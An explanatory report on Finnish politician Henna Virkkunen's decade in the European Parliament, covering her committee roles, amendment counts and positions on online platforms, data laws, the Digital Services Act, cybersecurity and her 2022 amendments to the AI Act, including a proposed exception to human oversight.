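# Henna Virkkunen's record on AI and digital policy in the European Parliament, 2014–2024

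## What was Virkkunen's role in the European Parliament?

Henna Virkkunen (born 1972), a Finnish centre-right politician, was a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from 2014 to 2024. Since 1 December 2024 she has been executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy at the European Commission, the European Union's executive. Her post covers the Commission's work on artificial intelligence, online platforms and cybersecurity. Parliament amends and adopts most EU laws jointly with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. While Virkkunen was an MEP, the two institutions passed many of the digital laws she now oversees.

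Virkkunen had more experience of government than most new members when she took her seat in the European Parliament in July 2014. The Parliament's *Curriculum Vitae* for her lists three Finnish ministerial posts: education from 2008 to 2011, public administration and local government from 2011 to 2014, and transport and local government for a few months in 2014. Earlier she had worked as a journalist on the newspaper *Keskisuomalainen*, as a communications planner and as a researcher at the University of Jyväskylä, and from 1997 she sat on Jyväskylä's city council. She entered the Finnish parliament in 2007 and was a vice-chair of her party, the National Coalition Party, from 2008 to 2014. The party belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the European Parliament. She was re-elected in 2019 and June 2024, then gave up her seat at the end of November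 2024 to join the Commission.

### Committee posts

MEPs do most of their work on laws in committee, so a member's committees largely determine which laws she works on. Virkkunen's main committee was the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), which handles energy, telecoms, data and cybersecurity. Parltrack's *Henna VIRKKUNEN*, her page in a database that draws on Parliament's documents, lists her as a full member from 1 July 2014 to the end of her second term, and again from July 2024. She began as a substitute on the Committee on Transport and Tourism (TRAN). Substitutes may attend and speak, but they vote only in place of an absent full member. She became a full member on 24 March 2021 and stayed until July 2024.

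Her other posts were shorter. From 14 September 2020 to 23 March 2022 she was a substitute on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, which took evidence and wrote recommendations but had no power to amend legislation. From 24 March 2022 to 18 July 2023 she was a full member of the committee of inquiry into Pegasus, which can take over a phone, and equivalent spyware. In 2016 and 2017 she had been a substitute on the inquiry into emissions measurement in the car industry. In her brief third term she was also a full member of the women's rights committee and a substitute on the budgets and environment committees.

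Energy and transport therefore took up a good part of her time throughout, which matters for reading the numbers further on.

### How an EU law passes

For most EU laws, only the Commission can make a proposal. Parliament sends the proposal to a lead committee. Other interested committees may write an opinion, which is a set of amendments that the lead committee can accept or ignore. The lead committee votes on its report, and the full Parliament, called the plenary, then adopts a position. Parliament's negotiators take that position into talks with the Council, usually with the Commission present. If the two sides agree on a text, both hold a final vote on it.

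The AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, went through this whole process. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The committees on Internal Market and Consumer Protection and on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs shared the lead. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the procedure, credits their joint report to Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The industry, culture, legal affairs, environment and transport committees also gave opinions, which were printed with the report (European Parliament, 2023).

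Virkkunen sat on two of those five committees, ITRE and TRAN, but led the work in neither. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the EPP, wrote ITRE's opinion. Her draft, the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), was dated 3 March. Other members then proposed changes, and the final version, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), followed on 14 June. ITRE was an associated committee, which under Parliament's rules gave it more say on points within its remit than a committee giving an ordinary opinion has. In TRAN, Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese social democrat, wrote the text that became the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Transport and Tourism* (2022) that July.

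The lead committees voted on 11 May 2023 and the plenary on 14 June. Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* gives the plenary result as 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. That vote set the position that Benifei and Tudorache took into negotiations with the Council. The plenary voted on the negotiated text in March 2024. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 523 members in favour, 46 against and 49 abstaining. The EPP was close to unanimous, with 153 for, one against and four abstaining.

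### Who controls the text

The rapporteur is the MEP who drafts a committee's position and leads its negotiation, which is the strongest position an individual member can have on a file. The rapporteur proposes which amendments to merge into compromises and, in the lead committee, speaks for Parliament in talks with the Council. A majority can overrule the rapporteur, but its members have to organise to do so. The rapporteur for an opinion drafts a smaller document in the same way, and usually loses control of it once it reaches the lead committee.

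Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file and negotiates compromises on its behalf but does not write the draft. A shadow's influence depends on the votes they can bring, so a shadow for the EPP, the largest group, is seldom a minor figure.

Everyone else on the committee can table amendments, alone or with colleagues, and vote. A co-signatory has the least control, because someone else may have written the text she signs, and what happens to it afterwards depends mostly on the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs.

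Virkkunen tabled amendments to the AI Act, spoke in the plenary debate on it in June 2023 and voted, but she had no negotiating role. The Act does not appear in Parltrack's *5 Opinions of Henna VIRKKUNEN*, which covers the opinions she wrote as rapporteur in her second term, or in its *8 Shadow opinions of Henna VIRKKUNEN*. Two of the eight shadow opinions do concern AI. One is about the international law of its civil and military uses, and the other is about the digital single market and AI for consumers. Both contributed to own-initiative reports, the non-binding resolutions in which Parliament states a view or asks the Commission to act.

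She had more control on other files. She was one of the rapporteurs for a non-binding report on online platforms and led Parliament's work on the law on cybersecurity in the EU's own institutions. She also wrote ITRE's opinion on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out the duties of online intermediaries and platforms. She was a shadow rapporteur on the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products.

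*Henna Virkkunen*, a short profile by Knowledge4Innovation, incorrectly describes her as a former rapporteur on blockchain technologies. The file in question is Parliament's 2018 resolution on distributed ledgers, the shared databases of which blockchain is the best-known type. Parltrack names Eva Kaili, a Greek social democrat, as its rapporteur and lists Virkkunen as the EPP's shadow rapporteur, one of six shadows, each from a different group. Virkkunen would have helped shape the compromises on Kaili's draft.

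### The size of the record, and what the counts are worth

By August 2024, Parltrack had linked 4,258 amendments to Virkkunen's name. The table lists the main digital files alongside some of the larger ones on energy, climate and the environment.

| File | Field | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative fuels infrastructure (charging and refuelling points) | Energy and transport | 263 |
| Nature restoration | Environment | 218 |
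| Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy | 171 |
| Governance of the energy union | Energy and climate | 124 |
| Emissions trading for aviation | Climate | 115 |
| Digital single market (non-binding) | Digital | 96 |
| Digital Services Act | Digital | 76 |
| AI Act | Digital | 74 |
| Online platforms (non-binding) | Digital | 50 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Digital | 42 |
| European strategy for data (non-binding) | Digital | 40 |
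| Data Act | Digital | 32 |
| Data Governance Act | Digital | 29 |

The AI Act accounts for less than two per cent of the total. Adding every other file with artificial intelligence or robotics in its title brings the figure to about 150 amendments, still under four per cent. Her speeches show a similar pattern. Parltrack's *140 Plenary speeches of Henna VIRKKUNEN*, which starts in July 2019, lists mostly debates on energy, transport, the economy and foreign affairs, and roughly one title in ten is plainly about digital law, cybersecurity or spyware. From these lists alone, a reader would probably take her for an energy and industry politician with a steady second interest in technology.

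On the AI Act, Virkkunen also tabled fewer amendments (74) than several members who had a formal role in it. Parltrack's *Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)* (the number is the AI Act's procedure code) lists 460 for Maydell. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN* lists 363 for Hahn, a German liberal who was a shadow on the lead committees' report. The totals for shadows on committee opinions are much closer to Virkkunen's. Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI* lists 113 for Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish social democrat who shadowed Maydell's opinion, and its *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN* lists 95 for Warborn, a Swedish EPP member. Virkkunen's total is respectable for someone with no post on the file, though the figure is slightly misleading.

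The total of 74 amendments includes repeats. At least ten of the texts in Parltrack's *74 Amendments of Henna VIRKKUNEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* appear twice under different numbers. For instance, an exemption for scientific research is both amendment 121 and amendment 264. This is probably because she and her co-signatories submitted the same package in both the ITRE and TRAN committees. She therefore asked for well under 74 separate changes.

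Joint signatures are a bigger problem and affect the whole record. EPP members on a committee often sign amendments as a bloc. Parltrack lists the Spanish member Pilar del Castillo Vera as co-author of 1,193 of Virkkunen's amendments and the Romanian Marian-Jean Marinescu as co-author of 1,164, each more than a quarter of the total. Maydell shares 449 with her, while Kumpula-Natri, from the same country but another group, shares five. A signature is good evidence that Virkkunen was willing to back a text in public, but poor evidence that she wrote it, thought of it or would have fought for it. The database does not record who drafted each amendment.

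The numbers also give equal weight to an amendment that adds a whole article and one that changes a few words of a recital, the explanatory text at the head of a law. Long laws attract more amendments than short ones. The totals include every amendment tabled, whether or not the committee adopted it or it reached the final law.

Virkkunen's amendment counts can be lowest where she had the most power, because a rapporteur writes her changes into the draft report and has less need to table them separately. She led the laws on cybersecurity in the EU institutions and on rest periods for coach drivers. Parltrack's list of her amendments by file does not include the first and shows four amendments for the second. Ranking her priorities by amendments alone would put both laws near the bottom.

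The totals can show where she was active and roughly how she divided her time. Readers can also use them to find the texts, which are much better evidence of what she wanted.

In *What were tech commissioner-designate Virkkunen's policy concerns as an MEP?*, Euronews journalist Cynthia Kroet reviewed the questions Virkkunen submitted to the Commission in her first two terms. In 2014–2019 she asked 40 written questions, seven of them on technology, and eight oral questions, two of them on technology. In 2019–2024 she asked 76 written questions, 15 of them on tech and industry, and six oral questions, one of them on technology.

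Virkkunen's parliamentary questions suggest that her attention to technology was fairly constant over the ten years. Kroet reads them as a sign of growing interest in tech files such as audiovisual law, and the number of written questions on technology did double. But Virkkunen was asking more questions about everything. Technology's share of her written questions rose from 17.5 per cent to just under 20, and with oral questions included it hardly moved, from about 19 per cent to a little over 19. The category for the second term also includes industry, which may account for the rise. These figures measure her attention rather than her influence, because a question obliges the Commission to answer but doesn't change any law.

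## What did she argue for on data, online platforms and cybersecurity?

Virkkunen's first sizeable digital file was Parliament's response to the Commission's strategy for a digital single market. The strategy, published in May 2015, was meant to let people and companies buy and sell online anywhere in the EU under much the same rules. ITRE and the internal market committee responded jointly in a non-binding report, "Towards a digital single market act". The rapporteurs were Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, and Evelyne Gebhardt, a German social democrat, and Virkkunen was the EPP's shadow rapporteur. The text adopted in plenary in January 2016 asked the Commission to examine whether proper enforcement of existing law could deal with the problems around online platforms. Virkkunen took much the same line in her own report the following year.

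### The platforms report

Virkkunen wrote that report with Philippe Juvin, a French EPP member from the internal market committee. It dealt with all kinds of online platforms, including marketplaces, app stores and social networks. Parliament adopted it on 15 June 2017 by 393 votes to 146, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Online platforms and the digital single market* (2017). (Kroet's article wrongly gives the year as 2018.) Agence Europe's *Definition of platforms discussed at European Parliament* describes a committee meeting on the draft in March at which MEPs disagreed over whether a definition of platforms was useful. The amendments in the European Parliament's files are numbered up to at least 462.

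The result was a cautious position on new regulation. According to the European Parliament's summary, MEPs rejected a single EU definition of platforms because they differ too much, and preferred to define them in the laws for each sector. They wanted the Commission to propose new measures only where appropriate and after a thorough impact assessment. They also wanted to stop platforms from becoming monopolies and to help European ones grow. Somewhat at odds with their caution about regulation, they asked the Commission to consider legislation against false news.

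Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that stores other people's content is not liable for illegal material until it knows about it, and must then remove it quickly. Parliament asked the Commission for clearer rules on how to notify platforms of illegal content and how they should remove it, with guidance to help them comply, but did not ask it to scrap the liability regime. Parliament was more critical on copyright. In *European Parliament*, a legal note on the resolution, Ó Fathaigh (2017) highlights a passage in which MEPs blamed the unclear legal status of content platforms for a "transfer of value" away from the creative industries.

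The two rapporteurs, Virkkunen and Juvin, wanted somewhat different things. The European Parliament's *Agenda Europeia para a Economia Colaborativa* (2017) records their speeches of 14 June, in a joint debate on platforms and the sharing economy. Juvin argued that the liability rules had to change because many platforms no longer just store material but select it, recommend it and make money from it. Virkkunen, speaking in Finnish, said that the existing regime worked very well for trade in goods. She accepted that hate speech and fake news were new problems, but she asked for Commission guidance and more information about voluntary measures. She said that platforms neither could nor wanted to act as a truth commission.

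In that speech, she argued that Europe must not slide into over-regulation. She wanted to treat platforms sector by sector, in the same way online as offline, and pointed out that Europe often did not enforce its existing laws well enough. She worried most about Europe's very small share of the market value of the world's platforms. On liability, at least, the resolution is closer to her speech than to Juvin's. Pierre Moscovici, speaking for the Commission, read the report as support for enforcing existing rules before designing new ones.

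Other MEPs criticised the report for opposite reasons. Daniel Dalton, a British Conservative, called it "far too restrictive" and said his group had tabled an alternative. Curzio Maltese, from the Left group, thought it too weak and wanted platforms to carry full editorial responsibility for what they publish. The Czech Eurosceptic Petr Mach saw the passages on harmful content and false news as censorship. Kallas doubted that any filter could make moral judgements, and the Austrian Green Michel Reimon thought some of the amendments moved towards censorship and surveillance. Virkkunen had said when she opened the debate that lawmakers had to balance action against illegal content with freedom of expression, but she offered no rule for doing so.

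Her own group was also divided. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, complained that "gatekeeper" platforms, which other businesses must use to reach customers, followed only their own rules. He wanted tougher competition rules urgently. In 2018 the Commission proposed a law on how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them, and Parltrack links Virkkunen's name to 30 amendments on that file.

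### Access to data

Virkkunen again worried that Europe was falling behind, this time about AI, in *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence is key to European competitiveness*, an undated article for the policy magazine *The European Files*. She most likely wrote it between June 2021 and May 2022, around the time Parliament was starting work on the AI Act. She discusses the AI Act proposal of April 2021 and treats the Data Governance Act, which became law in May 2022, as still in preparation. Her investment figures also match ones that the European Investment Bank published in June 2021.

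She first argued that if European companies used AI on a large scale, they would produce more, run their factories better and monitor their supply chains more closely, and living standards would rise. But Europe had "fallen far behind" the United States and China. In her view, whoever won the race to develop and deploy AI would also decide the norms for its use, so the EU was trying to catch up by setting standards through regulation, as it is known for doing. She hoped that the AI Act would influence other countries as the General Data Protection Regulation had.

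Virkkunen writes that regulation is "not enough alone", because European companies, especially small ones, must be able to use AI. For that, she says, the EU must drastically improve investment, skills and the free circulation of data.

She reported that the EU accounted for only 7% of annual equity investment in AI and blockchain, while the United States and China together accounted for 80%. She expected most companies to adopt or build on existing AI tools rather than develop their own, and said that deployment also needed money, partly because infrastructure would have to change. She said that a third of the people working in Europe lacked basic digital skills, and proposed better education, training throughout a career and more skilled workers from outside the EU. She was concerned that a few very large digital companies held too much data. She wanted other companies to have access to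 it, and she wanted existing data to be reused more.

The investment figures are the weakest part of this argument. Equity investment is money put into companies in return for a share of them, so the figures are decent evidence that Europe was building less AI and blockchain than its rivals. They are much weaker evidence about use, the article's main subject, because a European manufacturer can buy an American AI tool even if no one has invested in a European AI company.

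Virkkunen's argument about data is easier to test because she named two laws that were supposed to help. The Data Governance Act covers, among other things, data held by public bodies in which others have rights, such as personal data or trade secrets. She wrote that it would allow public-sector data to be used for purposes other than the original one. This slightly overstates the law, which sets conditions for reuse but does not oblige public bodies to permit it. ITRE, under its rapporteur Angelika Niebler of the EPP, did push in the same direction as Virkkunen's article. According to the European Parliament's *European data governance (Data Governance Act)*, the committee wanted public bodies to avoid agreements that give one user exclusive rights to their data. This was the committee's position and can't simply be attributed to Virkkunen.

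The Data Act is about data from connected products. A modern tractor, for example, records how it runs, and the manufacturer usually controls the recordings. Under the Act, the farmer can get this data and have it passed to someone else, such as an independent repairer. The Commission argued in recital 6 of its proposal that broad access rights were better for the economy than exclusive ones. Parltrack's *32 Amendments of Henna VIRKKUNEN related to 2022/0047(COD)* includes amendment 113, which adds to that recital a passage on the importance of letting data sharing through voluntary contracts continue to develop.

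The amendment makes a small change to a recital, which creates no rights or duties by itself, but it does qualify the article. When data is shared by contract, the company that holds it can refuse or set its price, and the Data Act was meant to address the fact that many users had too little bargaining power to get their data that way. She apparently wanted both legal rights and voluntary deals. The amendment suggests that she was also thinking of the manufacturers, which in Europe are often large industrial firms with valuable data.

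Parliament adopted its position on 14 March 2023 (European Parliament, *Data Act*, 2023), by 500 votes to 23 with 110 abstentions. According to Parliament's summary, MEPs kept the central requirement that manufacturers design connected products so that users can get their data. The recital in the final law also mentions voluntary agreements, though other members and the Council may have wanted that just as much.

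An amendment to Parliament's earlier resolution on data strategy is weaker evidence of her views. Parliament lists her last of the ten EPP signatories, headed by Maydell, who proposed citing a joint declaration by member states on building a "next generation cloud". Citing a declaration commits nobody to anything, but her signature does place her among the EPP members who were interested in European cloud computing by then.

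Her interest in data predated these texts. Kroet found that in her first term Virkkunen had asked the Commission how it would ensure that enough data was available for innovation, and whether it planned to harmonise liability rules across Europe.

### The Digital Services Act, copyright and telecoms

In December 2020 the Commission proposed the DSA, a single law for online intermediaries, with the heaviest duties for the largest platforms. This was very different from the sector-by-sector approach Virkkunen had recommended in 2017. As rapporteur for ITRE's opinion, she worked within the new framework and concentrated on its cost to small companies. Parltrack's *Activities of Marisa MATIAS related to 2020/0361(COD)* dates the opinion to 28 September 2021.

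ACT, a trade association for app developers whose sponsors include Apple, praised her draft in *An update on the DSA* (2021) for proposing new safeguards and resources for micro, small and growing companies. It contrasted this with the draft by Christel Schaldemose, the Danish social democrat who led the file in the internal market committee. Schaldemose had removed exemptions for small companies from the Commission's proposal, and ACT urged the committee to take up Virkkunen's recommendations instead.

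Virkkunen defended this approach when the plenary debated the law on 19 January 2022. In her speech, recorded in the European Parliament's *Πράξη για τις ψηφιακές υπηρεσίες* (2022), she wanted companies from outside the EU to follow European rules when they operate in Europe, and said that what is illegal offline should also be illegal online. She also wanted to spare the smallest companies heavy administrative burdens, and said that ITRE had introduced "various exemptions" for them. The final DSA does exempt small and micro platforms from many platform duties. But the Commission had proposed exemptions from the start, so ITRE's opinion probably only added to the pressure to keep them.

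European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaigning organisations, objected in *DSA should promote open and fair digital environment* (2021) that the law would turn platforms into "judge, jury and executioner" over online content. It was criticising Schaldemose's draft, not Virkkunen's opinion. Virkkunen's speech in the plenary debate was about business. Speaking after her, Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party called for a right to use digital services anonymously wherever possible, and Mikuláš Peksa of the Czech Pirate Party warned that one country's removal order could delete content that is legal in another. Margrethe Vestager, for the Commission, came closer to their concern when she added that what is legal offline should also be legal online.

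Virkkunen took a stricter view of liability on copyright than she had in 2017. Kroet counts six written questions on intellectual property and audiovisual law in her second term. In one, from 2021, she told the Commission that film and television companies were suffering "severe losses" from illegal use of their work. She asked it to ensure that the DSA gave no "liability privileges", meaning the protection from liability that she had defended for trade in goods. The two positions are compatible if pirated films are treated as a special case, and the 2017 resolution had already treated copyright more strictly.

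In another question, in May 2021, Virkkunen asked about support for the audiovisual sector's recovery and how the Commission would guarantee full territorial exclusivity. Film producers often sell rights country by country, and exclusivity means that only the broadcaster that buys the Finnish rights can show the film in Finland. These sales help finance films, but they also keep national markets separate, which is more or less what the digital single market was meant to end. Virkkunen was taking up the concerns of an industry that did not want that kind of single market. She also asked whether the Commission's planned common media data space, a scheme for sharing data within the sector, would include streaming platforms that had a competitive advantage.

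By November 2023 she was asking for measurable cuts in regulation. The Commission was planning to overhaul telecoms law, and in a written question she called for "ambitious, quantitative targets" to cut unnecessary rules, with active monitoring of progress. She wanted the remaining rules to encourage investment, be predictable and favour no particular company or technology. She also asked whether the Commission meant to remove any unnecessary telecoms regulation before its term ended. This went further than her 2017 warning against adding too many new rules. Targets would make progress easy to check, but someone would still have to decide which rules were unnecessary, and the passages Kroet quotes don't name any.

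### Cybersecurity

On cybersecurity, Virkkunen worked mainly on laws that impose duties. She led work on one covering the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, which passed in 2023. Each must now manage its cyber risks under a common framework, with senior managers responsible, and assess how well protected it is at least every two years. After a significant incident, it must send an early warning within 24 hours to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A board drawn from the institutions monitors compliance and can issue warnings and recommend audits, but it cannot impose fines.

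In November 2022, while Virkkunen was working on the file, attackers flooded Parliament's website with traffic, taking it offline for several hours. As rapporteur, she probably worked on more of this text than of any other digital law in her ten years as an MEP. The text placed no obligations on private companies, so it did not test her views on regulatory burdens.

Virkkunen was the EPP's shadow rapporteur on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must design these products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The reporting duties have applied since September 2026, and most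 of the others start in December 2027. Nicola Danti, an Italian liberal, was the lead rapporteur, so it is hard to attribute any one provision to Virkkunen.

The Cyber Resilience Act also applies to some AI systems. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure, and must meet other requirements on matters such as data and human oversight. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, and if a company sells it as software for employers to install, both laws apply. If the program meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection required by the AI Act, it is presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The manufacturer must still show separately that the program is accurate and robust, and meet every other requirement for high-risk systems.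 In most cases the AI Act's assessment procedure also covers cybersecurity, so the company doesn't have to go through a second one.

This should save some duplicate work, though perhaps less than it seems. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study commissioned by ITRE, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that the two laws align only partially, which leaves some uncertainty about how to interpret them. They found a similar problem with the Data Act, because an AI provider may also hold data that it has to share, and then has to comply with both the Data Act and the AI Act. They judged that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted on its own, but that together they are complex and may burden small European companies more than multinationals. Virkkunen had warned about burdens on small companies for years, and she had worked on several of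 these laws.

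## What did she try to change in the AI Act?

Virkkunen had worked on AI for several years before the AI Act reached Parliament, but only on non-binding texts. She tabled amendments to Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which dealt largely with liability for harm caused by robots, and to its 2019 resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics. She was then shadow rapporteur for two opinions on AI, in 2020 and 2021. She also co-signed EPP amendments in the special committee on AI, whose final report Parliament adopted in May 2022, by which time she was also trying to change the AI Act.

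### The amendments of 2022

Parltrack lists 74 amendments by Virkkunen, but only 37 distinct texts. The page omits her co-signatories and prints deleted and inserted words together without marking which are which. Comparing the amendments with the Commission's proposal shows most of what she added, but it doesn't reveal simple deletions because the deleted words still appear on the page.

Some of the package probably came from the Council. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a partial compromise text. Virkkunen's definition of an AI system required it to work by "learning, reasoning or modelling". Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* quotes the same words from the presidency's definition, which was meant to exclude more traditional software. But the presidency had not had time to cover Articles 8–22, according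 to the note introducing the draft (Council of the EU, 2021). Those articles include the rules on data and human oversight, so her changes to them must have had another source.

The table follows six of her changes from the Commission's proposal to the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Virkkunen, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | No specific rules | No duties just for marketing it | Duties for makers of foundation models | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
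| Power to override or stop a system | Overseers have both | Exceptions to both | Exception to stopping only | No exceptions |
| Data sets | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | "Sufficiently" so for the purpose | Sufficiently representative, vetted for errors, as complete as possible | Sufficiently representative; error-free and complete as far as possible |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt | Exempt before marketing, except real-world tests | Exempt, except real-world tests |
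| Personal data in sandboxes | Reuse for certain public-interest systems | Reuse for any AI system, with safeguards | Public-interest limit stays | Reuse for listed public-interest purposes |
| Serious incidents | Harm to health, property, the environment or infrastructure | Also breaches of fundamental-rights duties | Also breaches of fundamental rights | Also breaches of fundamental-rights duties |

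### General-purpose AI

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. A program was high-risk, for example, if it was meant to rank job applicants. A large language model can rank applicants, translate letters or write software, and the proposal had no specific rules for such models.

Virkkunen proposed a new Article 52a under which marketing a general-purpose system would not, by itself, bring it under the Act. Anyone who then sold or used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. This would apply even if they had not modified the system, and whether or not it was open source. If a Finnish recruitment firm built a hiring tool on an American language model, the Finnish firm would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, and the American company would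 not have to meet any of them.

She very likely took this from the Slovenian presidency. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes an article with the same number and basic rule. It also quotes a recital stating that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Virkkunen's amendment to the definition of "intended purpose" contains the same phrase, with "shall" in place of "should". In May 2022 France, which held the next presidency, proposed deleting the article and giving some duties to providers of general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk ones, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

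There was a reasonable case for her clause. The firm that sells a hiring tool knows its purpose and can test it for that purpose, while the maker of the underlying model can't foresee every use. If makers had to meet all the high-risk requirements because someone might use their model for hiring, some might keep their models out of Europe, and small open-source developers might stop publishing theirs.

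The recruitment firm could not do everything the Act would require of it. It would be responsible for the quality of training data that the model's maker had chosen and might keep secret. It could test the finished tool but might be unable to correct the model, and nothing in Article 52a obliged the maker to help. This fits badly with Virkkunen's concern for small companies, because the makers of the largest models are mostly big American firms and many of their customers are small European ones. Some dangers also arise outside regulated uses. If a model helped people write malicious software, her text would not have required its maker to do anything about it.

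These objections seem stronger than the case for the clause, although a duty on makers to share information would have dealt with some of them.

Neither ITRE nor TRAN included Article 52a in its opinion. TRAN adopted a narrower rule, under which anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. In June 2023 the European Parliament accepted a similar rule for companies that substantially modify a general-purpose system, but required the original provider to give them documentation and technical help. Parliament also wanted makers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, to reduce foreseeable risks and involve independent experts in testing.

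The final Act also divides responsibility between the makers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them. Makers must document their models, inform those companies, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models are among the most powerful. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system, as Virkkunen and many others wanted.

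### Human oversight

The Commission wanted the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Virkkunen's text made an exception to both powers for cases where the system was "considered state-of-the-art" and human intervention was "deemed to increase risks or otherwise negatively impact the system's performance". She also wanted overseers to have an "appropriate" understanding of the system, rather than the full understanding the Commission had asked for.

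People overseeing a system sometimes make things worse. Stopping an industrial process halfway can be more dangerous than letting it finish, and a tired operator may dismiss a correct warning. If a well-tested system makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, requiring that they always be able to overrule it could do harm.

But the exception was much broader than this argument justified. "State-of-the-art" describes how a system compares with others, and even the best one available may be unreliable. The text would also have allowed the exception when intervention lowered performance without endangering anyone. A recruiter who reinstates a candidate rejected by the software may lower its measured accuracy, but the recruiter is there partly to catch mistakes about individuals. The text also didn't specify who would do the "deeming", though in practice it would probably have been the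 provider, who has an interest in the answer.

A stop button matters most when a system fails in a way its makers did not expect, which is also when their earlier judgement that people should not intervene is least reliable.

Like Virkkunen, the European Parliament's TRAN committee wanted an exception. It adopted one for both powers, but replaced the state-of-the-art test with a requirement for "clear evidence". It also wanted overseers to be able to recognise when a system's decision was preferable to human oversight. The ITRE committee proposed no change to this article.

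Parliament's position of June 2023 had a similar exception for the stop button, but did not limit the power to override the system's output. It also required that a stopped system come to a halt in a safe state. The final Act keeps the safe-halt requirement and has no exception. This is a better answer to dangerous interruptions, because the provider has to make stopping safe and cannot leave the button out.

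### Data sets, research and sandboxes

The Commission's article on data required data sets to be free of errors, which no large data set is likely to be. Virkkunen wanted them to be "sufficiently" relevant and representative in view of the system's purpose. Her amendment largely copied this wording from the Commission's own recital 44, including the recital's "should" in place of the article's "shall". In EU laws "should" does not normally create a duty, so the change might have turned a requirement into a recommendation, perhaps by accident.

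ITRE asked for "best possible efforts" on data quality, and TRAN wanted data to be as complete as possible. The final Act is close to Virkkunen's text but keeps "shall". Her amendment probably made little difference, because so many members sought similar changes.

She also proposed adding a sentence to recital 44 saying that compliance with state-of-the-art security and privacy standards could be "a sufficient solution for bias monitoring". The sentence is not in the final Act. It is hard to see how this would work, because such standards protect people's data but don't show whether a hiring program rejects more women than equally qualified men.

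Virkkunen proposed two exemptions for research. One covered systems developed and used only for scientific research and development. The other covered any research and development that did not lead to marketing a system or putting it into service, so it would have covered a company's product development as well as university science. Both ITRE and TRAN adopted versions of these exemptions and added ethical or fundamental-rights conditions. A progress report by the Council of the EU (2021) indicates that the presidency was also clarifying which systems and outputs fell outside the Act, apparently including those used for research.

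The final Act contains both exemptions, and the one for scientific systems is very close to her wording. The Act's exemption for research and testing before marketing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a company trying out a hiring program on real applicants. Her text had no such limit.

Her proposal on sandboxes was more distinctive. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before marketing it. EU data protection law normally prevents an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The Commission proposed allowing such reuse in sandboxes for certain systems in the public interest. Virkkunen's text had no public-interest condition and would have let any organisation reuse the data it held if this was necessary to develop, test or validate an AI system, subject to "appropriate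 safeguards". An online shop, for instance, could have used its customers' old orders to train a marketing system.

TRAN adopted this clause word for word. It is the clearest sign of her package in either opinion, because the presidency's note does not list the sandbox article as changed, though another member may have drafted the clause. Parliament did not keep it, and instead wanted every member state to set up at least one sandbox and data protection authorities to help supervise the use of personal data. The final Act allows reuse only for listed public interests, such as health, energy and transport safety, and sets detailed conditions.

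### Serious incidents and the remaining texts

One of her amendments would have added breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights to the definition of a serious incident. A hiring program that illegally discriminated against women would then have counted, even if it had injured nobody. This would have made the Act's wording stricter, but it mostly aligned the definition with a separate article in the Commission's proposal, which already required providers to report malfunctions that breached such duties.

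The European Parliament's ITRE committee adopted the same clause, but TRAN did not. Parliament's wording in June 2023 was slightly different, and the final Act is closer to Virkkunen and ITRE's version. The final definition is weaker in another respect, because it covers only incidents that lead to harm, while Parliament's also included those that "might have led" to it.

Several of the remaining texts would have narrowed the Act:

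- The Commission wanted providers to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system intended to interact with them. Virkkunen limited this to systems whose "primary function" was interaction, which might have left out a chatbot inside a banking app. The final Act does not have this limit.
- The Commission would be able to add uses to the high-risk list if they posed at least as much risk as those already on it. She wanted the risk to be "serious" as well. The final Act does not require this.
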